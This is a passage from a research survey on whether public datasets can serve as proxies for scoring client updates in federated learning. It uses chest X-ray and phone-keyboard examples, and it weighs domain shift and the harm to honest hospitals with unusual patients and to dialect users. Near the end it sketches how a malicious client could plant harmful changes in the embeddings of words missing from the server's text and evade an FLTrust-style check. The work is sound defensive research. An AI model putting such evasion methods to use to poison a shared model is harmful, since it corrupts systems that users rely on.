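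AUC doesn't depend on how common a disease is, but the server needs enough positive cases to compute it. A random sample of 100 images from the NIH's ChestX-ray14 would contain one pneumonia case on average, and about 30% of such samples would contain none. A public dataset has an advantage over a small sample from the clients because the server can pick as many positive cases as it needs from the 1,353 in the full dataset.

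### Whether images or labels are to blame

Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, attribute poor transfer between datasets more to the labels than to the images. They trained models on several public collections and tested them on the others. Models transferred best for an enlarged heart, edema (fluid in the lungs) and effusion (fluid around them). They transferred worst for "infiltration", a vague term for an abnormal shadow, where performance was inverted between the NIH and PadChest datasets. This is a real case of the reversed roofs example, in which an honestly trained model can score worse than guessing.

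More than half of the findings were almost unaffected, and Cohen and colleagues reason that a difference in the images alone would have affected more of them. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because a change of scanner could easily hide a faint shadow without hiding an enlarged heart. Their comparison of labels for the same images is stronger evidence. Other teams had relabeled some NIH images, and for pneumonia, the F1 score between their labels and the NIH's was as low as 10%, where 100% means the two sets of positive labels are identical.

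A server could respond by scoring clients only on findings with reliable labels, such as an enlarged heart. It would then miss an attack on the pneumonia label, just as a proxy without frog images misses an attack on the frog class. It is better to have radiologists relabel a few hundred public images using the clients' definitions, which costs money but requires no access to the clients' patient data.

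### Conflicting results from 2025 and 2026

Rafferty and Rajan trained seven kinds of network on each of the four collections and tested them on all four, using six labels and only back-to-front images. The table shows the average AUC in percent for one of them, DenseNet161. Each column is a possible proxy.

| Training images | ChestX-ray14 | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
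| ChestX-ray14 | 92.1 | 51.6 | 65.2 | 72.3 |
| CheXpert | 55.0 | 84.8 | 56.1 | 76.6 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 47.8 | 50.1 | 87.9 | 49.0 |
| PadChest | 81.4 | 64.6 | 57.8 | 94.4 |

If these figures are typical, one chest X-ray dataset is a poor proxy for another. A server with ChestX-ray14 images could not distinguish a model trained honestly on MIMIC-CXR from one with scrambled parameters.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, found much better transfer. They also trained on NIH images, but tested on images that panels of radiologists had labeled. For a similar network, the average AUC over eight findings fell only from 85.7% at the NIH to 82.4% at Stanford. Over the ten findings they could compare between the NIH and two hospitals in Hanoi, the average rose from 82.9% to 89.3%, which they attribute to cleaner labels.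 A carefully labeled foreign dataset might therefore be better for evaluating a model than a large, automatically labeled one from the same hospital.

The two studies' results differ by about 30 points on how well NIH models work on Stanford images. Label quality may explain part of this, but Cohen and colleagues also used automatic labels and still saw good transfer for several findings. Label quality also can't easily explain why models trained on MIMIC-CXR did no better than guessing on CheXpert, since the same software labeled both datasets. Rafferty and Rajan also removed some examples of the common classes before splitting the data, and ran each experiment with a single random seed. The AUC of their models trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on PadChest ranged from 48.5% to 86.0% depending on the network, so some of the failures probably come from the training rather than from the hospitals,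 although they conclude that the pair of datasets matters more than the choice of network. The results of Chapagai and colleagues are the better guide for common findings, but they trained at only one hospital, so their results cannot show how a proxy would rank several honest hospitals.

Even their models failed at giving yes or no answers. With decision thresholds set on NIH images, the network detected 42.4% of edema cases at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford. It still ranked Stanford's patients well, with an AUC above 82%, but nearly all of its edema probabilities fell below the threshold. In Rafferty and Rajan's tests, one network trained on ChestX-ray14 made the opposite mistake on MIMIC-CXR, calling nearly everything positive. Error-rate tests such as ERR are a bad choice for a medical proxy because they use yes or no answers. A server could avoid the problem by comparing how the clients'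 models rank the patients.

### The risk to an honest hospital with unusual patients

A direction test such as FLTrust's can also put an unusual hospital at a disadvantage. Suppose the shared model gives patients a 10% chance of pneumonia on average. The server's update, computed on NIH images, lowers the bias for pneumonia because only 1.2% of those patients have a pneumonia label, while Mount Sinai's update raises it because 34.2% of its patients do. As with the frog bias, the other parameters may still keep the cosine positive, but the two updates conflict on this one even if Mount Sinai is honest.

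Age could have a similar effect. In the PadChest images that Rafferty and Rajan used, only 6.3% of patients were under 40. If a server used 100 of these images, chosen at random, as the root dataset to evaluate a hospital that mostly treats young adults, only about six would come from patients under 40.

*Byzantine robust federated learning for heterogeneous brain MRI using multisignal gradient fingerprinting* lists scanner faults, poor calibration and too few labels among the innocent causes of updates that damage the shared model. Giving such an update little weight may be justified, even though it would be wrong to treat the hospital as an attacker.

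Defenses without server data also penalize unusual hospitals. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested eight aggregation rules on three medical datasets, each split by the hospital or region that supplied the data. The median, trimmed mean and similar rules gave the least influence to whichever site sent the most unusual updates. For heart disease, this was the smallest site, a Swiss hospital with 6% of the training data. For breast cancer and skin lesions, it tended to be the larger sites. A public proxy would change which hospitals count as unusual, because the server would compare them with the proxy instead of with one another. Hospitals whose data resemble the NIH's or Stanford's would probably benefit.

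Malkani also measured how excluding an honest hospital affects accuracy. Leaving out the largest hospital lowered accuracy by 15.0 to 19.1 points for heart disease and by 7.5 to 10.4 points for skin lesions. When that hospital stayed in and attacked the skin lesion model, accuracy under rules that weight every hospital equally fell by only another 2.3 to 3.8 points. In a small federation, wrongly rejecting a large hospital can reduce accuracy more than keeping it under a robust rule, even if it attacks.

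Small federations still have a reason to want server data. The medical federations in the benchmark that Malkani used have two to six members. Krum needs at least five clients to tolerate one attacker, and with four hospitals and two attackers, none of the robust rules he tested is valid. FLTrust, which uses server data, has no such minimum, but its experiments had at least 30 clients. Unlike a server with thousands of phones, a group of six hospitals can call a low-scoring member to ask about its patients and scanners before excluding it.

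Even data from a participating hospital may be a poor match for its later patients. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of chest X-rays from the same institution. The AUC was 76% on the first set and 67% on the second, which covered nearly another year of the pandemic.

### Distillation with public X-rays

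In *Preserving Privacy in Federated Learning with Ensemble Cross-Domain Knowledge Distillation*, Gong, Sharma and colleagues (2022) tested distillation with public medical images from a different source than the simulated hospitals' own data. Some hospitals had NIH images and others had CheXpert images. The public data were 26,684 chest X-rays, used without their labels, from a pneumonia detection contest run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

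Unlike FedDF, FedKD has only one round of communication and never sends the clients' models to the server. Each hospital trains its own model to completion, runs it once on the public images and shares the scores. The server rounds the scores, averages them, adds random noise to protect patients, and trains a new model to reproduce the result. For each finding, a hospital's weight in the average is proportional to its number of positive training examples.

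The new model had an AUC of 75.0% on NIH test images with three hospitals that all held NIH images. Adding three CheXpert hospitals raised this to 76.1%. On CheXpert images, the AUC was 82.4% with the three CheXpert hospitals alone, and adding the three NIH hospitals lowered it to 80.9%. Gong and colleagues stress the gain and the combined model's coverage of 14 findings instead of 12 or 8, but the loss is just as relevant to a hospital deciding whether to join.

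The domain gap in this experiment was also narrower than it appears. Cohen and colleagues list the RSNA contest among the datasets that reuse NIH images with new labels, so the public images and half of the hospitals' images came from the same source. Gong and colleagues used 86,524 NIH images as private data and describe no step to remove duplicates. If the contest images were a random sample of ChestX-ray14, about three quarters of them would also be in the private data, and the hospitals' scores on those images would be better than on new ones.

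*Federated Learning with Privacy-Preserving Ensemble Attention Distillation* (2022) extends this kind of distillation to outlining brain tumors and reconstructing brain images, including cases where the public images come from a different type of scan than the private ones. Its results are further evidence that distillation can tolerate a poor match between public and private data.

Gong and colleagues did not test FedKD with malicious hospitals. A hospital could get most of the weight for pneumonia by falsely claiming to have thousands of pneumonia cases, and the server could not check the claim.

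### The missing test of an external root dataset

No published poisoning defense appears to have been tested with a medical root dataset from a hospital outside the federation, though one may have gone unnoticed because the literature is large. FLTrust's test on colorectal cancer images is the closest in subject, but its root data came from the same collection as the clients' data.

Other medical tests don't fill the gap. *Lancelot* (2024), which runs robust aggregation on encrypted updates, uses the official data split of MedMNIST, a set of medical image benchmarks. The review *Federated Learning for Medical Image Analysis with Deep Neural Networks* describes a defense that looks for outliers among ten clients with chest X-rays or skin images. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* uses the median to defend against a hospital that adds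 noise to its training data.

The data for a proper test already exist. Clients could hold images from the NIH and Boston, and the server could score the clients using radiologist-labeled images from Stanford, then repeat the test with matched images. Until someone does this, the cross-hospital studies suggest only that a chest X-ray proxy could work for common findings.

### Rare diseases, records and laboratory results

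For rare diseases, the server may not find enough examples to score the hospitals. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a contest in chest X-ray classification, had an external test set of 79 NIH images for one of its tasks. Three showed an infarction (tissue that died from a lack of blood) and one showed osteopenia (low bone density). A server could not use a single image of osteopenia to tell an honest hospital from a malicious one. The images are also not a typical sample of patients, because the organizers searched radiology reports for candidates and had radiologists confirm them.

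One public set of hospital records, MIMIC-IV, comes from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-CXR but covers only patients who came through its emergency department or intensive care. A more basic problem is that hospitals record the same facts in different ways. *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer* describes a project on heart scans at several hospitals, where different naming schemes made it hard even to find the right scan for each patient.

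Laboratory results also differ in units. The same level of creatinine, a measure of kidney function, might appear as 1.0 in a hospital that uses milligrams per deciliter and as 88 in one that uses micromoles per liter. If the server's public records use a different unit from a client's, a model from an honest client will make absurd predictions on them. Rescaling each hospital's values to the same average and spread, as Malkani did for the heart data, removes the difference in units. But it also gives the average intensive care patient and the average clinic patient a value of zero, although the intensive care patient is much sicker. The relation between inputs and labels then differs between the proxy and the clients. The claim that medicine has no good proxy is mostly right for such data.

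### Access and overlap

Public medical datasets often come with conditions. Anyone can download ChestX-ray14, but Stanford limits CheXpert to noncommercial research, which could rule it out for a company that runs a federation. Each user of MIMIC-CXR must complete a training course and sign an agreement not to share the images. Only the server needs access in FLTrust or FedDF, but in FedMD or FedKD every hospital runs its model on the public images, so each hospital needs permission to use them before it can take part.

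A public dataset can also contain a client's own patients. If Stanford Hospital joined a federation whose server used CheXpert, it might already have trained its model on those images, so a low loss on them would be weak evidence that the hospital was honest. The other hospitals would look worse in comparison. The server could ask each hospital whether it had contributed to the dataset, and avoid datasets from participating hospitals.

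Searching for duplicates is less reliable. In the skin lesion data, Malkani found 49 pairs of identical image files, 17 of which had one copy in the training set and the other in the test set. Removing the 17 test images changed accuracy by less than 0.16 points without an attack. But publishers of medical images routinely resize or compress them, and a search for identical files misses those copies.

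## Keyboard text: why public writing is a poor stand-in

A phone keyboard such as Gboard suggests the next word as the user types. A language model gives every word in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the keyboard shows the three most likely. This is classification with thousands of classes, but nobody has to label the examples, because the correct answer is the word that comes next in the text. Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, write that Google's federated applications typically infer labels from user activity this way. A server can also download billions of sentences from the web as root data, but people write differently on phones than on web pages.

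### Two sentences that end in "on my"

The unfinished message "sry im on my" is likely to continue with "way", "phone" or "lunch", while the unfinished web sentence "I first posted this recipe on my" is likely to continue with "blog", "website" or "site". The same spelling can also stand for different words. In a message, "ill" is often "I'll" without the apostrophe, so "be" is a good guess for the next word, while on a web page "ill" is more likely to come before "health".

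A large model could use the earlier words to tell the two kinds of text apart. Keyboard models are small, so learning one kind can make them less accurate on the other. Suppose the shared model gives "blog" a probability of 20% in the web sentence, and a client that trains honestly on its own messages returns a model that gives it 5%. The loss on that word rises from 1.6 to 3.0, even if the client's model is now better at predicting messages.

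*Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) lists words that users type but Gboard's vocabulary lacks, including new terms such as "Wordle", unusual capitalization such as "tuesday", stretched spellings such as "cooool", and typing errors. Gboard's Spanish vocabulary also lacked many names of people, brands and places. Some missing words appear only after a corpus is collected. For example, web text collected in 2019 cannot contain "COVID-19". Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes language as changing continuously.

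Many people also mix languages within a message, which can cause problems even when the server has real typing data. Google's *Federated Learning for Emoji Prediction in a Mobile Keyboard* (2019) used text from people who had agreed to share snippets, but kept only sentences that a language detector confidently labeled as English. Such a filter probably removes many sentences that mix English with Hindi or Spanish.

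### Server logs compared with phones

*Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (Hard, Rao and colleagues, 2018) compared two ways to train the same small network for Gboard users. One model learned on a server from 7.5 billion sentences that users had agreed to share. The other learned by federated averaging from 600 million sentences on 1.5 million phones. Both datasets were real typing, mostly in chat apps. But the server's logs came only from Google's own apps and contained short phrases, averaging 4.1 words, while the phones stored longer text, including text from other apps.

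The table shows recall, the percentage of words that the model's first suggestion got right. The n-gram model is Gboard's older system, based on counts of short word sequences. Recall in live use is lower for every model because it also includes times when someone opened the keyboard and typed nothing.

| Model | Server logs | Text on phones | Live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram | 13.0 | 12.5 | 5.24 |
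| Server-trained network | 16.5 | 15.0 | 5.76 |
| Federated network | 16.4 | 15.8 | 5.82 |

The two networks are practically equal on the server's logs. On the phones, the federated one is 0.8 points ahead, although the margins of error are 0.5 and 0.3 points, and it also did slightly better in the live test. A server that compared the two networks on its logs would have missed the better one, even though the logs came from the same keyboard. The n-gram model came last in all three tests, so the logs were good enough to detect a large difference in quality, but client models in a single round usually differ much less.

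Hard and colleagues did not test on public text, but they write that its distribution often fails to match that of the users.

### What web text adds before federated training

In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) pretrained Gboard's models on C4, a large collection of public web text, before training them on phones with privacy noise. Pretraining saved about 1,000 of the several thousand rounds a model usually needs. The benefit leveled off, and they used only half of C4.

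Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can Public Large Language Models Help Private Cross-device Federated Learning?*, measured the same effect using Stack Overflow posts as the clients' private data. After pretraining on C4, a collection of web text, their model predicted 16.9% of the next tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. After 1,600 rounds of federated training, accuracy was 27.3% with strong privacy protection and 30.1% with weaker protection. Without pretraining, the same federated training reached 20.5% and 24.5%. Pretraining helped, but training on the clients' data added at least ten percentage points. Stack Overflow is also public, so this gap is between web pages and a programming forum, and typed messages may differ even more from web pages.

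The best measurements on real typing come from Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*. They used a large language model to find or write text resembling phone messages, without seeing any users' typing. To produce the filtered version of C4, the language model selected pages on topics that people were likely to discuss on their phones. To produce the synthetic chat, it wrote conversations between people of various ages and turned some of the filtered pages into conversations. The researchers then trained a small keyboard model on each dataset and tested it on more than 100,000 phones in each of three runs. The table shows next-word accuracy in percent before any training on users' data.

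| Pretraining text | Size | US users | Indian users |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 782 GB | 11.82 | 4.41 |
| Filtered C4 | 136 GB | 14.25 | 4.91 |
| Synthetic chat | 29 GB | 13.08 | 4.01 |
| Filtered C4 and synthetic chat | 166 GB | 14.52 | 5.25 |

Discarding 83% of C4 raised accuracy for US users by 2.4 points, so most of the web text was lowering it. The synthetic chat was better than C4 for US users but worse for Indian users. A server that chose between them by testing on US users would therefore have chosen the wrong one for India, even though both groups were typing in English. Wu and colleagues take the weaker results in India as a sign that the synthetic text is less like Indian users' typing. They do not break down the errors, so the share due to dialect, mixed languages or vocabulary is unknown.

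A further test used only text that was at least as probable under a model trained on users' phones as under the pretrained model. Accuracy for US users rose to 15.09% with just 32 GB of text. This filter kept about half of the synthetic chat but only an eighth of the filtered C4, which suggests that even the web pages on suitable topics were mostly unlike messages. Using this method in a defense would require care, because malicious clients could influence the model that selects the text.

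Even the best of these datasets did not replace users' data. Federated training took about 600 rounds to reach 17% US accuracy with the combined dataset, and about 1,100 with C4. In *Synthetic and federated*, Xu and Zhang (2025) still call private training on user data critical for launching Gboard's small models. They write that some characteristics of mobile typing are hard to capture with public data and developers' knowledge.

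### Why pretraining text may be a bad judge

These results show that public text is useful for pretraining, but they do not show whether a server can use it to evaluate client updates. There is reason to expect it to work less well for that. Client updates can correct errors the model learned from web text during pretraining, and a server that scores updates on web text may reject those corrections.

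Using the same public corpus for pretraining and validation could be especially harmful. Pretraining brings the model close to the point where its loss on web text stops falling. An honest update that teaches it to predict messages will then often raise that loss, so a client that returns the model unchanged could score higher than one that improved it. FLTrust would have a related problem. The proxy's gradient is normally most useful early in training, but pretraining on the proxy has already covered that stage. The server's update would therefore consist largely of random variation between batches, making the trust scores unreliable from the first round.

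Loss tests would have trouble at this stage even with matched data. Xu and colleagues observed that accuracy may fall in the first few rounds of federated training after pretraining, so a server that rejected every update causing a temporary drop might never get past those rounds.

A server could pretrain on web pages and score clients on synthetic chat, so the model would at least not start near the minimum of the scoring loss. Wu and colleagues suggest synthetic data for evaluation on the server, but they did not use it to score clients. They also suggest FreD, the private Fréchet distance, for comparing such text with the text on the phones.

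### Users of dialects and smaller languages

A proxy that lacks a word has the same weakness as one that lacks a class. If the server's text never contains "yaar", a Hindi word for "friend" that many Indians use in English messages, the server's update conflicts with updates from people who type it often.

The effect on FLTrust's trust scores can be calculated for another part of the model. Each word has an input embedding, a list of 96 numbers that the model looks up when the word appears in a sentence. If the server's training text in a round does not contain a word, that word's input embedding does not change, and the server's update is zero there. A client's changes to it add to the length of the client's update but not to its overlap with the server's. If a share $f$ of the update's squared length lies in such embeddings, then

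$$\cos(g_i,g_0) = \sqrt{1-f}\,\cos(g_i',g_0),$$

where $g_i'$ is the client's update without those changes. With $f = 0.5$, an honest client loses 29% of its trust score just because it uses words that the server's text lacks. People who write in a dialect or mix languages would probably have a larger $f$ than others, although only measurements on real clients could show by how much.

The same formula shows how an attack could escape notice. A malicious client could send an honest update and add harmful changes to the embeddings of words the server lacks. With $f = 0.36$, the client would keep 80% of the trust score that the honest update alone would receive. If enough clients did this, the keyboard would make bad suggestions after those words. Loss on the server's text would not reveal the damage, because the model never looks up those embeddings when it reads that text.

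A small root dataset has this problem even if it matches the clients' typing. One hundred messages with an average of 4.1 words contain at most 410 different words, or 1.4% of a vocabulary of 30,000. About 100 root examples were enough for FLTrust in digit recognition, but a next-word model would probably need far more. Public text has the advantage of being plentiful. C4 contains 99.6% of the words in Gboard's US vocabulary, although the server would need large batches to cover many of them in one round. The conversations that Wu and colleagues generated from scratch with a language model contain only 79.3%, which leaves out about 6,200 words despite totaling 19 GB. Those they converted from web pages contain 99.0%. Validating on the text that sounds most like messages may therefore miss more attacks on uncommon words than validating on ordinary web pages.

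Google trains separate models for different languages and regions, which should reduce the harm to Indian users of English, for example, but does not help people who write differently from most others in their region. Even a region's own vocabulary can be incomplete. Sun and Sun describe how Google improved Gboard for Spain, where the missing words included ordinary verb forms specific to speakers there, such as "cuidáis" and "invitáis". They add that Gboard's vocabulary is still under development for some languages, and that one of its private methods for finding new words is less accurate for languages with fewer users. A server would therefore have the most trouble improving its proxy for the users who most need a better one.

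### Tests of defenses on text

FLTrust's experiments do not show whether public text can protect a keyboard model, because none of the six datasets contains text and the root data always came from the same source as the clients' data.

Studies often simulate clients with Reddit or Stack Overflow posts, and a test on either would have the same limitation if the server's examples came from the same forum. In a proper test, clients could hold Reddit posts while the server scored the clients on Stack Overflow, then on Wikipedia, and then on other Reddit posts as matched data. FreD measures the distances between these collections. The test should report accuracy separately for users of dialects, because a small group could lose most of its influence with little effect on average accuracy. It should also include an attack that targets words missing from the server's text.

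### The claim about Google's employees

Substitutes for public writing include employees' typing, snippets that users agree to share, and text generated by language models. Cao and colleagues write that Google has employees type on Gboard to create the root dataset for federated next-word prediction. Their source, *Federated Learning*, a 2017 blog post by the Google researchers McMahan and Ramage, mentions neither employees typing nor a root dataset. It describes a test of federated learning for Gboard's search suggestions and lists better language models for the keyboard as a future hope.

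Google's later papers describe other sources of server data: shared snippets in Hard et al. and web text in Xu et al. *Applied Federated Learning* (2018), which covers search suggestions, says that Google's developers never had access to the training data. Employees may still have typed text for some other purpose, so the claim could be true, but the cited source does not support it.

Secure aggregation, which the blog post also describes, might prevent Google from using such a dataset to score clients, because it hides the individual updates that FLTrust, Zeno and FedVal need. Xu and colleagues used it for two of more than twenty models. For those two, the server could still test the combined update on public text and reject the whole round, but it could not tell which phones had caused the damage.
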